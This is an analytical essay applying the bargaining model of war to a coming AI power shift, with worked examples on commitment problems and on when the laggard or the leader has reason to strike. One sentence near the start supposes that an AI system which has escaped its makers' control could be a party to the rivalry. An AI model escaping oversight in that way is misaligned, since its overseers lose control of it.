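# How the Size and Permanence of an Expected AI Lead Decide Which Side Has Reason to Strike

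## Why rational rivals fight, and what a power shift changes

Advanced AI may change the relative power of states and companies. If two rivals expect one of them to pull far ahead, the one behind may want to attack before that happens, and the one ahead may want to attack before it loses its advantage. Political scientists have long studied similar situations among rising and declining great powers. One of their main tools is the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal.

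The side ahead in AI is the leader and the side behind is the laggard. Either may be a state, a developer or, in some scenarios, an AI system that has escaped its makers' control. The technology that might put the leader ahead is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Some writers believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that this prospect is dangerous whether or not the belief is true, because the mere possibility could set off an arms race.

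### The puzzle of war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that it is not enough to explain a war between two rational sides by saying that each expects to gain more than it loses. A small example makes the reason clear.

Suppose that the leader and the laggard dispute something worth 1, such as territory or influence over a region. If they fight, the leader wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.12 by fighting, measured in the same unit. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 to the leader and 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28 to the laggard. Each side therefore expects to gain from war, but the two values add up to only 0.76 because fighting destroys 0.24 that they could have shared. Any peaceful division that gives the leader between 0.48 and 0.72 leaves both better off than war would.

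This set of divisions is the bargaining range. In general, if the leader wins with probability p and the costs of war are c₁ for the leader and c₂ for the laggard, the range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂. Its width is the sum of the costs, so it exists as long as war costs anything.

A lopsided balance of power does not close the bargaining range. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.68 and 0.92. The laggard now has to settle for less, but it still does better than it would by fighting. The size of an AI lead is therefore not enough on its own to make war inevitable.

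Fearon's result assumes that there is one true probability of victory and that both sides know there is, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the two can divide the prize as finely as they wish. It also treats each side as a single rational actor, which sets aside leaders who misjudge the costs of war or leave others to bear them, though Fearon thinks both matter a good deal in practice. The costs of war are measured relative to the stakes, so the same destruction counts for less when the prize is larger. A side that believes AI will settle who runs the world may therefore see a narrower bargaining range than it would in a border dispute. The prospect of nuclear retaliation tends to widen the range by raising the expected costs of war.

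### Three ways for a deal to fail

If a better deal always exists, something must stop the two sides from reaching or keeping it. Fearon considers three possibilities: private information, indivisible stakes and commitment problems.

Private information means that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them. In the example, suppose the leader thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, and the laggard thinks its own chance is 0.6. The leader will then accept no less than 0.68, and the laggard no less than 0.48. These minimums add up to 1.16, so no division can satisfy both sides. Sharing information may not solve this. Before the war of 1904, Japan had better intelligence about the coming fight than Russia did, but could not use it to win concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing explanation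 of the Japanese war plan would have spoiled the plan.

AI is prone to this kind of problem. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that existing measures of AI capabilities are imprecise.

Indivisible stakes are prizes that the parties cannot split, such as a throne. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much, since states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. Robert Powell, another political scientist, went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), pointing out that two sides that cannot split a prize can still draw lots for it. A lottery that gives the leader the whole prize with probability 0.6 offers both sides the same odds as a war and saves them the 0.24. But the loser of the draw may refuse to hand the prize over. On this argument, indivisibility is really a commitment problem, and only two explanations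 remain.

A commitment problem arises when a deal would suit both sides, but one of them will later be able and willing to break it. Suppose both sides in the example know that next year the leader's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 and stay there, and that whoever wins a war keeps the prize for good. A permanent split of 0.65 for the leader and 0.35 for the laggard would be better for both than a war today. But next year a war will be worth only 0.1 − 0.12 = −0.02 to the laggard, so it will give in to any demand, and the leader will have reason to demand more. No court or police force can hold the leader to this year's promise. Knowing this, the laggard compares the value of a war now with the value of the peace it will have to accept later.

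The leader can still be generous to the laggard this year, while the laggard is strong. Powell gives an inequality for when that generosity cannot make up for the laggard's later losses.

When a power shift is coming, the problem is commitment, because the leader will be tempted to renegotiate once the balance of power has changed, even if it is not greedy or treacherous by nature. Secrecy does not cause this problem. More openness can help two sides who disagree about their relative strength, but it does not help a laggard that correctly foresees its own decline, and it may make matters worse by removing the laggard's doubts. Fearon stresses that preventive war in his model happens even though the two sides agree about their relative power, and partly because they do.

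Powell finds something like this in 1939. There was uncertainty about Hitler's aims throughout the 1930s, but in Powell's account the British moved towards war as they became more certain of those aims and concluded that they faced an adversary they were unwilling to satisfy. This is hard to reconcile with the view that wars come only from a lack of information.

The historical evidence that commitment problems cause wars is suggestive but not strong. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself argues more cautiously that in 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and that Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it had grown. Yet the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so their fear of decline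 made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it alone.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attack is made because the attacker expects to be weaker later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to attack. People often confuse the two. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the attacker would still want to strike if it knew its rival would never start a war. A side with a purely pre-emptive motive would not, but one with a preventive motive might, because it fears the bargaining that follows the shift in power. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq a great deal of leverage over a country that depended on that oil.

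Pre-emption depends on the advantage of striking first. Suppose the leader has a 0.75 probability of winning if it attacks first and 0.45 if the laggard does, and each side's cost of war is 0.12. The leader then needs a share of at least 0.63 to refrain from attacking. The laggard needs at least 0.43, which leaves the leader no more than 0.57. No division keeps both sides from attacking, because the advantage of going first (0.30) is larger than the combined costs of war (0.24). Fearon doubts that advantages of this size have caused many wars on their own, because the European powers had been at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems harder to solve.

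AI could create preventive and pre-emptive motives for striking at the same time. A laggard might fear what the leader will be able to demand in two years and, in a crisis, that the leader's forces are about to attack. These motives need different remedies. Weapons that can survive a surprise attack weaken the pre-emptive motive, but they remove the preventive one only if they also stop the leader from gaining the leverage the laggard fears.

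### Size, speed and duration

A power shift here means a change in each side's chance of winning a war. A leader can have much better AI than its rival without a power shift if the AI does little to improve its military prospects. Shifts differ in their size (how far the chance of winning moves), speed (how quickly it moves) and duration (how long the change lasts). Three simple curves show these properties separately. The figures are the leader's chance of winning and are illustrations rather than forecasts.

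| Curve | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent jump | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Temporary peak | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Slow rise | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

All three curves reach the same height, so the shift is the same size in each. The temporary peak differs from the permanent jump only in duration, and the slow rise differs from the permanent jump only in speed. Fearon works out the case of a permanent jump in his 1995 article. With the permanent jump, the value of war to the laggard drops from 0.28 to below zero within a year. With the slow rise, it drops by 0.03 a year, so the laggard loses little by waiting another year and the two sides can adjust their bargain as they go.

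In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, the political scientist Jack Levy argues that the strength of a state's motive for preventive war depends on, among other things, how fast it expects to decline and how far behind it expects to end up.

An intelligence explosion could make a power shift happen quickly. The term means rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that each generation helps to build a better one. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in AI engineers' use of AI coding agents. They also report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production before they change anything, so a jump in AI capability would lead to something closer to a slow rise in military power.

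How long a lead lasts depends largely on diffusion, the spread of AI capability to others through publication, copying, theft, independent discovery or sale. If a laggard can steal or reproduce the leader's systems within a year or two, what would have been a lasting jump in the leader's relative power becomes a temporary peak.

A lead is decisive if the laggard could no longer resist the leader's demands. In the example, the laggard gives in to every demand once its chance of winning is no greater than its cost of fighting, which happens when the leader's chance of winning reaches 0.88. Both the jump and the peak cross that threshold in the first year.

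Writers on AI often use a stronger concept, the "decisive strategic advantage". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Because this definition requires permanence, it leaves out a lead that is overwhelming for eighteen months and then gone. They consider that case elsewhere in the paper, where they note that rivals might expect to catch up and would then need reassurance only until the situation changed.

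They also doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level. Fearon is also sceptical in a 2025 essay on nuclear weapons. But if the laggard's government believes its rival will gain a decisive lead, it has reason to strike whether or not that lead would ever have come.

### The simple rule

These pieces suggest that the side falling behind has reason to strike before its rival gains a decisive, lasting lead, but that if the lead will be temporary, the leader has reason to strike before it fades.

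In both cases, the side that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now. That side is the laggard before a permanent jump and the leader at the top of a temporary peak. At that peak, the leader's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.90 to 0.60. If the laggard accepts terms now, the leader cannot count on it to honour them after catching up.

Expert judgement on AI only partly supports the rule. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and judge the absolute probability of war to be low. They find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop one from forming, which makes the leader the more likely attacker. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the laggard would attack. They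 argue that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so not see the shift coming, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. They add that this could change if one side's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

The rule is also less simple for a temporary peak, because both sides have a reason to strike, at different times. The laggard has a reason to strike now, before the leader's chance jumps to 0.90, and the leader has one in year 2, before its chance falls back. The danger to the laggard depends on what the leader can do with two years of dominance. If the leader can achieve lock-in, meaning an advantage that no longer depends on staying ahead, a temporary lead has the same consequences for the laggard as a lasting one.

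## When an expected shift leaves no deal that both sides prefer to war

A coming shift in power does not always lead to war. The side about to grow stronger would rather make concessions than fight, because war is destructive and its rival will soon be too weak to demand much. But it may be unable to concede enough to prevent war. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) derived a test for when this is the case. The test applies to any pair of rivals in which one is rising and the other declining. Before an AI breakthrough, the leader is rising and the laggard is declining. When a temporary lead peaks, these roles reverse.

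### How much the rising side can promise

Powell treats the prize as a flow rather than the single sum of 1 used in the earlier examples. The disputed territory or influence yields a benefit worth 1 in every period, forever, and the two sides bargain in each period over how to divide it. A period can be any length of time, such as a month or a year.

Both sides care somewhat less about the future than about the present. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a side values next period's benefits relative to this period's. If the benefits are worth 1 each period, the lifetime prize is worth 1 + δ + δ² + ... = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9.

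Either side can start a war at any time, and the winner takes the whole prize in every period from then on. The rising side wins with probability p₀ if the war happens now and p₁ if it happens next period or later. Fighting costs the rising side c(rising) and the declining side c(declining), in the same units as the lifetime prize. Both sides know all these numbers.

If the declining side fights now, it can expect

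(1 − p₀)/(1 − δ) − c(declining).

Peace gives it something today and something later. Today the rising side can hand over the whole of this period's prize, which is 1, but no more than that. From next period the rising side can get p₁/(1 − δ) − c(rising) by fighting, so it will never settle for less. The declining side can have at most what remains of the lifetime prize after that. Valued from today, the best peace it can hope for is therefore worth

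1 + δ[1/(1 − δ) − p₁/(1 − δ) + c(rising)].

No deal can keep the peace if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

**δp₁ − p₀ > (1 − δ)(c(declining) + δc(rising)).**

The left-hand side is the shift in power, with next period's power discounted. The right-hand side is the cost of war as a share of the lifetime prize, since multiplying by (1 − δ) is the same as dividing by that prize, 1/(1 − δ). War becomes unavoidable when the shift is large compared with the costs.

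Powell states the same condition in different notation. He writes it as δΔ > (1 − δ)p₀ + d + δr, where Δ is the rise in the chance of winning, and d and r are the declining and rising sides' costs per period. Replacing d with (1 − δ)c(declining) and r with (1 − δ)c(rising) gives the version above.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that δ is 0.9, the leader and the laggard now have equal chances of winning, and war would cost each of them 1.2, or 12% of the lifetime prize of 10. The threshold on the right-hand side is then 0.1 × (1.2 + 0.9 × 1.2) = 0.228.

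If the leader's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, just under the threshold. If the chance is about to rise to 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31, well over the threshold.

| Leader's chance rises from 0.5 to | Leader's value of war after the shift | Most the laggard can get from peace | Laggard's value of war now |
|---|---|---|---|
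| 0.8 | 6.8 | 3.88 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 2.98 | 3.8 |

A deal that both sides prefer to war exists only if the rise stops below about 0.81. With a rise to 0.8, the leader has to give the laggard the entire prize in the first year and 32% of it in every later year, which leaves the laggard only 0.08 better off than if it had fought.

It is also doubtful that the leader would keep to such a deal. Once the leader's chance of winning is 0.8, a war is worth only 0.8 to the laggard, or 8% of the prize each year. The laggard would then accept 8% rather than fight, so a leader offering 32% is offering four times what it needs to. Powell's test assumes the most favourable case for peace, in which the leader takes no more than its war value and the laggard keeps everything that peace saves. War is therefore certain if a shift fails the test and still possible if it passes.

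In his 2004 article, the declining side makes the offers, so it can keep these savings. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell also discusses a later Fearon model in which the rising side makes every offer and always leaves its rival with only the value of fighting. The threshold in that model falls to (1 − δ)²c(declining) if the rising side gives up the entire first-period prize. In the worked example, this threshold is only 0.012, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.57 is enough to cause war.

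Between 0.57 and 0.81, peace depends on who sets the terms after the shift. A leader that has just pulled ahead has little reason to leave all the gains from peace to its rival, so the cut-off of 0.81 is probably too optimistic.

### Comparing the shift with what peace saves

Powell's 2006 article states the result more generally. Each side can guarantee itself some amount by fighting, and the bargaining surplus is what remains of the prize after subtracting both amounts. If the amount one side can guarantee itself is about to grow by more than the surplus, there is no peaceful outcome that both sides will stick to.

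In the worked example, each side can guarantee itself 3.8 now, so the surplus is 10 − 7.6 = 2.4. After a rise to 0.8, the leader can guarantee itself 6.8, which is worth 6.12 today. The surplus is just enough to cover this gain of 2.32. After a rise to 0.9, the gain is 3.22, which exceeds the surplus.

Powell proves that the condition for war can never hold if the balance of power stays the same from one period to the next, however lopsided it is, because the amounts the two sides can guarantee themselves do not grow. A leader that has been far ahead for years, and will stay far ahead, can therefore live at peace with a laggard that has adjusted its expectations.

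The same logic applies to coups and secessionist wars. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's work on political transitions, as Powell describes it, a rich elite can stage a coup only in bad economic times. The poor majority would like to buy off the elite with low taxes, but one period of low taxes is not enough. Once times improve, the threat of a coup disappears and the majority has no reason to keep taxes low. The elite foresees this and stages a coup while it can. In Fearon's model of secessionist wars, a government that is briefly weak cannot credibly promise rebels lasting control of their region, because it will probably be strong again next year.

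In these cases, as in the AI case, the rising side has to compensate the other side over several periods, but it will become strong enough that it no longer needs to. If it could hand over everything at once, the problem would be much smaller.

### How much depends on the way war is costly

Fearon's 1995 version has the same basic structure, with a single permanent jump in one side's chance of winning. Powell's restatement assumes that fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, instead of imposing a separate cost on each side. If both sides are very patient, war follows when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the size of the jump.

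Whether a deal exists can depend on how the costs of war fall on the two sides. Suppose war destroys 24% of the prize, equal to the combined costs in the worked example. War today is still worth 3.8 to each side. But after a rise to 0.9, the leader expects only 0.9 × 7.6 = 6.84 from fighting, compared with 7.8 in the worked example, because the likely winner bears most of the damage. The laggard can then get up to 3.84 from peace, just above the 3.8 it expects from war today, so a deal is barely possible again.

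The better assumption depends on the kind of war. Each side suffers casualties and spends money on weapons whether it wins or loses, while ruined cities and factories reduce what the winner gets. The direction of the effect is the same under both assumptions, but the exact point at which no deal is left that both sides prefer to war is different.

### Sudden jumps

The leader's ability to avert war through transfers also depends on how much time it has before the shift. In the worked example, one year's prize is 10% of the lifetime total, and that is the most the leader can transfer while the laggard is still its equal. If the jump to 0.8 comes within a month instead, the leader can transfer less than 1% in advance. With the same annual discount rate and the same costs as shares of the prize, the left-hand side of the test rises to about 0.293, above the threshold of about 0.239. A deal that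 was just possible when the shift took a year is therefore no longer possible.

As the jump becomes nearly instant, δ approaches 1 and the test becomes very simple. War follows if

**p₁ − p₀ > the two sides' costs of war added together, as shares of the lifetime prize.**

Here the costs come to 0.24, so any sudden jump beyond 0.74 leaves no deal that both sides prefer to war. In Powell's notation, the same limit is that bargaining is sure to fail if Δ is larger than r + d and the discount factor is close enough to one.

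The costs of war here are shares of the prize. If they were fixed amounts and the prize kept yielding benefits for a very long time, they would become trivial next to the prize as δ approached 1, and even a tiny jump would cause war. Powell finds this result in Fearon's later model and thinks it has little bearing on real wars. When he assumes instead that fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war, or about 0.32 if war destroys 24%.

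Yet a government that expected AI to settle who runs the world might see the losses from war as fixed and the prize as almost unlimited. It would then give up on bargaining over a much smaller expected shift than a government that saw AI as one source of national power among several.

The rule for sudden jumps also explains the danger of surprise attack. A side that bargains instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to an immediate shift in power toward the rival. In the earlier example of pre-emption, the advantage of striking first (0.30) exceeded the combined costs (0.24), so no deal could hold, just as none holds after a sudden jump of 0.30. Powell concludes that preventive and pre-emptive wars come from the same commitment problem, even though the attackers' motives differ.

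### Slow shifts can still add up

A shift that would rule out a deal if it came suddenly can leave room for one if it comes gradually. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in four yearly steps of 0.1. The first step gives 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04, far below the threshold of 0.228, and the later steps give even less. The laggard can receive the whole prize for four years before the leader's chance reaches 0.9, so its best possible peace is worth about 4.88, compared with 3.8 from fighting.

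But Krainin (2015) proved that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist long enough, so testing each step separately can be misleading.

For example, if the four steps stay the same but both sides are more patient, with δ at 0.98, the lifetime prize rises to 50, and a war cost of 12% is 6 for each side. The threshold for a single step is about 0.238, and the largest step gives only 0.088, so every step passes easily.

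If the laggard fights today, it can expect 25 − 6 = 19. If it keeps the peace, it can receive at most 1 in each of the first four years, which is worth about 3.9 today. After that, the leader can get 45 − 6 = 39 by fighting, which leaves 11 for the laggard, or about 10.1 in today's terms. The best possible peace is therefore worth about 14 to the laggard, well below the 19 it can expect from fighting today. Waiting a year and then fighting is worth less than 15, because the laggard's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.4 by then.

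The one-step test misses this because it assumes that the leader will be able to go on making generous offers after the first step. In fact, the leader's later offers must shrink as its power grows. Repeating the derivation over n periods gives a fuller test:

**δⁿpₙ − p₀ > (1 − δ)(c(declining) + δⁿc(rising)).**

The relevant quantity is δⁿ, the weight that both sides put today on benefits that arrive once the shift is complete. A slow shift gives the leader more time to make concessions, but those concessions count for less if the sides care a great deal about what comes afterwards. A five-year shift with a yearly δ of 0.98 is about equivalent to a one-year shift with a δ of 0.9, because 0.98⁵ is about 0.9.

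Suppose costs are 12% of the prize and the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 is steady. If δ is 0.9, the rise has to take at least three years for a lasting deal to be possible. If δ is 0.98, it has to take at least twelve.

Both permanent shifts in the opening table take the leader from 0.60 to 0.90, one within a year and the other over ten. The one-year jump leaves no deal if δ is above about 0.923, while the ten-year rise does so only if δ is above about 0.992. Slowing the shift makes peace much easier, but it does not help two sides that value the distant future almost as highly as the present.

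The sceptics' argument that procurement and production will slow AI's effect on military power is therefore less reassuring. Such delays may spread a one-year shift in power over five years, but a patient laggard that expects the shift to continue may still have reason to fight at the start.

Patience makes war more likely here, although in theories of cooperation it usually helps by making the threat of future punishment more effective. A short-sighted laggard would accept a few good years, but a patient one also considers what happens after they end.

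### Why war may come late

Krainin also concludes from his result that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. A variation on the worked example shows how this can happen.

Suppose δ is again 0.9 and the leader's chance of winning will stay at 0.5 this year and next, then jump to 0.9. No lasting deal is possible, because the laggard can get at most about 3.68 by keeping the peace for good and 3.8 by fighting now. But fighting will still be worth 3.8 next year, because the balance will not have changed. If the two sides split this year's prize equally and fight next year, each can expect 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.92, so both do better by delaying the war.

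A period of calm is weak evidence that two rivals have solved their commitment problem. They may both expect a war but have no reason to start it yet. The laggard loses nothing by waiting until the jump is close, and the leader welcomes the extra time. If the leader's power rises steadily instead, the laggard has less reason to wait, since each year of delay makes it weaker.

Krainin presents these results as connecting the bargaining model with power transition theory, an older body of work that links major wars to long-term changes in the relative power of states. In the bargaining model, shifts in power had seemed to lead to war only when they were sudden, while the older theorists studied historical shifts that took decades.

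### From the model to real rivals

The inequality is a better guide to when peace fails than to who fires first. The declining side has the motive for war, but it does not have to start the fighting. It could make demands that the rising side is bound to reject, or the rising side could see an attack coming and strike first. Levy notes that states wanting a preventive war sometimes prefer to provoke one, to shift the blame and gain diplomatic and domestic support. In 1914, he writes, German leaders wanted war to block the rise of Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. An observer who looked only at who moved first might have mistaken Russia for the aggressor.

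The test also assumes that both sides know the size and timing of the shift, but with AI neither side is likely to know them. A laggard that underestimates the shift may miss its best chance to fight, while one that overestimates it may start an unnecessary war. Fearon observes that uncertainty about a rival's motives can make a commitment problem worse. He also suggests that a state thought to be in decline may fight hoping to show that it is stronger than others believe. Powell's inequality does not include this motive.

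Another simplification is to treat each side as a single person. Powell shows that a government may prefer war even when its country does not, if winning would help it stay in office. Suppose a country has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would destroy 24% of a prize worth 1, and its rival would concede up to 0.696 to avoid fighting. War is worth only 0.456 to the country as a whole. But suppose also that the faction in office keeps 90% of the country's share and the other faction gets the rest, and that the present government has a 0.5 chance of staying in office if there is peace and a 0.9 chance if it fights and wins. The government then expects about 0.374 for itself from war and at most 0.348 from peace, so it prefers war even though power has not shifted between the two countries.

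The worked example assumes that keeping the peace requires no spending, but in practice rivals may have to spend heavily for as long as peace lasts. Powell mentions President Eisenhower, who in 1953 appears to have considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union partly because of the burden of deterring it indefinitely. Even a modest burden can rule out a deal. Suppose an arms race uses up 5% of the prize every year and a war would end the race. In the case where the leader's chance rises to 0.8, the most that the laggard can get from peace falls from 3.88 to 3.38, and the narrow deal is no longer possible. An expensive AI race could have this effect if both sides had to keep running it just to stay safe.

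The model also treats war as final. A limited strike that set the leader back by a year or two might be less destructive than a war, but it would not settle who gets the prize, and the laggard would face the same problem again once the leader had recovered. The model also assumes that the shift will happen, whereas real rivals might be able to bargain over whether it does.

It is hard to know how often expected shifts in power have caused wars. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a statistical test needs a measure of how leaders expected the balance of power to change, and the available data mostly record how it did change. Those data would omit any shift that a war prevented.

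In earlier work, Powell suggested that different rates of economic growth change military power too little to lead to war in this way, though he admitted that realistic numbers are very hard to choose for such a simple model. He finds the best direct evidence in domestic politics, where power can change hands overnight. Parties that win a legislature but expect to lose it again are more likely to lock in their policies by inefficient means, such as procedures that make the policies difficult to reverse. He could not easily see what would shift the balance of power between states so quickly.

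## Why a lasting, decisive lead gives the laggard a reason to strike

If only one country had superintelligence, the balance of power between states might shift as quickly as an election can shift it within one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out AI race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. A laggard could not resist such a lead or wait for it to end, so its only chance to fight is before the leader gains it.

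### Why the leader can wait

In the worked example, δ is 0.9, each side's war costs are 1.2 and the lifetime prize is 10. The leader's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and stay there. If the leader attacks now, its expected payoff is 3.8. If it waits a year, a war will be worth 7.8, or about 7.0 in today's terms.

The leader probably won't need to fight that war. Once its chance of winning is 0.9, fighting is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 to the laggard, which will therefore yield to any demand. Even if the leader gave up all of this year's prize, taking everything from next year on would be worth 9 in today's terms, more than twice what it would get by attacking now.

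A leader that expects a permanent lead therefore has no preventive motive before or after the shift, though it may still have a pre-emptive one. It has a strong interest in keeping things calm until the shift is complete, and it may make generous concessions to do so. The laggard can learn little about the leader's intentions from these concessions, because a leader that plans to take everything later has the same reason to make them.

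For the laggard, war is worth 3.8 while the two sides are equal and less than nothing afterwards. Its best moment to fight is just before the jump, but it may not know when that is. Suppose that the breakthrough has the same chance, h, of coming in any given year, and that the leader will take everything once it comes. If the laggard receives a share s of this year's prize and plans to fight next year, waiting is worth

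s + 0.9 × (1 − h) × 3.8.

If the two sides split the prize equally while they wait, the laggard's payoff from waiting falls below 3.8 once the annual risk h exceeds about 3.5%, and it does better to attack at once. If the leader hands over the entire prize each year, the laggard does better to wait as long as h is below about 18%. Concessions can delay an attack, but not for long when a breakthrough seems close.

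*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a joint volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains opposing views on whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge each other, and that a quicker and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is destabilising. Openness could stop a laggard from attacking years too early out of fear, but if the laggard faced a truly decisive lead, openness would also show it when its last chance to strike had come.

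### How the motive grows with the size of the lead

The laggard's motive to strike is the difference between what it can get by fighting now and what it can expect from peace. War now is worth 3.8 to the laggard throughout the table, which gives two values for peace. In both, the laggard receives all of the first year's prize. In the first, the leader then takes only what it could get by fighting and leaves the rest to the laggard. In the second, the leader sets the terms after the shift and leaves the laggard only what the laggard could get by fighting.

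| Leader's chance rises from 0.5 to | Peace with a generous leader | Peace if the leader sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.68 | 3.52 |
| 0.7 | 4.78 | 2.62 |
| 0.8 | 3.88 | 1.72 |
| 0.9 | 2.98 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 2.08 | 1.00 |

If the leader sets the terms, the laggard's motive to strike grows with the lead until the lead becomes decisive at 0.88. Beyond that point the laggard loses the whole prize, so a larger lead doesn't increase its motive.

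This ceiling exists only because the model limits the stakes to the disputed prize. Patell and Guest are concerned with a worse outcome they call "trampling", in which a state uses its AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. If the laggard could lose its independence as well as the disputed territory or influence, peace might be worth less than zero to it, and its motive to strike would keep growing with the leader's power.

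Overwhelming superiority would probably also lower the leader's cost of war. This would hurt the laggard even without a war, because the leader is willing to share only to avoid that cost. If the leader's cost of war fell to zero after the shift, the largest rise at which any deal is possible would drop from about 0.81 to about 0.69.

The length of the lead matters because it determines how long the laggard would be at the leader's mercy. Suppose the leader gives the laggard this year's prize, then takes every prize until its lead ends, after which the two sides are equals again and split the prize. Peace is worth about 3.95 to the laggard if the lead lasts four years and about 3.66 if it lasts five. The laggard would accept the four-year lead but fight to prevent the five-year one. Even these values assume that the leader will let the laggard recover.

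### Why promises lose their force

When the leader's chance of winning a war is about to reach 0.9, the leader would have to give the laggard all of this year's prize and promise it about 31% of the prize in every later year to make peace as good as war for the laggard. From next year on, the leader would have about 6.9 if it kept that promise and 10 if it broke it and the laggard gave in.

The laggard could threaten to fight if the leader broke its promise. But fighting would by then be worth less than nothing to the laggard, so the threat is hard to believe. Even if the leader believed it, the threat would not be enough, because a war would give the leader 7.8, more than the 6.9 it would get by keeping the promise. Something other than the laggard's army has to penalize the leader for breaking the promise. The penalty has to exceed 3.1, or 31% of the lifetime prize, and it has to work against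 a state that nobody can defeat.

Patell and Guest look for penalties of this kind and find most of them weak. A government that makes a public promise puts its reputation at risk, but its own voters may not mind if it breaks its word to a foreign adversary and the country gains. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the offender, but a dominant state may no longer care about those dealings. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its word, since a country that could prosper peacefully might not want to rule as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough on its own.

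A leader cannot prove its good faith by making a sacrifice now, because that works only when an aggressive leader would refuse to make the same sacrifice. An aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding an attack than a restrained one, since it wants to dominate its rivals later. It will therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained leader would, and doing so will not change what it wants to do with its power.

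The laggard also has to worry that the leader's intentions will change. A new government may take office, or the present one may become more ambitious as it gets closer to dominance. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Even a laggard that fully trusts the leader's current government may not want to depend on whoever holds power after the breakthrough.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans argue that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does, with a government effort like the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind this argument also imply that the race could start a war.

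Katzke and Futerman identify two assumptions but defend neither. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival. They point out that if both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and would have reason to attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, but it is preventive in the sense used here.

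The first assumption requires military capability to leap forward very quickly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene in time. It also requires superintelligence to undermine other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept that attacking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous, but they think a rival might gamble that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war.

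They see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand the importance of superintelligence. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against them.
- It might hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman think a project of this size would be too hard to conceal.
- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. But that would mean a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

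The United States loses its lead if rivals can steal the project's results, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

This is a good reply to anyone who holds both assumptions with confidence. It is weaker against someone who thinks rivals take superintelligence seriously enough to spend money on it but not to start a war over it. A government might join a race if it saw a 10% chance that the winner would dominate, since the cost of joining is modest compared with what it could lose. It would need to be much surer before attacking a nuclear power. The argument also assumes that states race for security. A government that wanted dominance might race precisely because its rivals had not noticed the opportunity.

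Katzke and Futerman also cite an AI-race war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the second-place states regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This shows that people playing a laggard often see a reason to strike, but players do not suffer the consequences of the wars they start.

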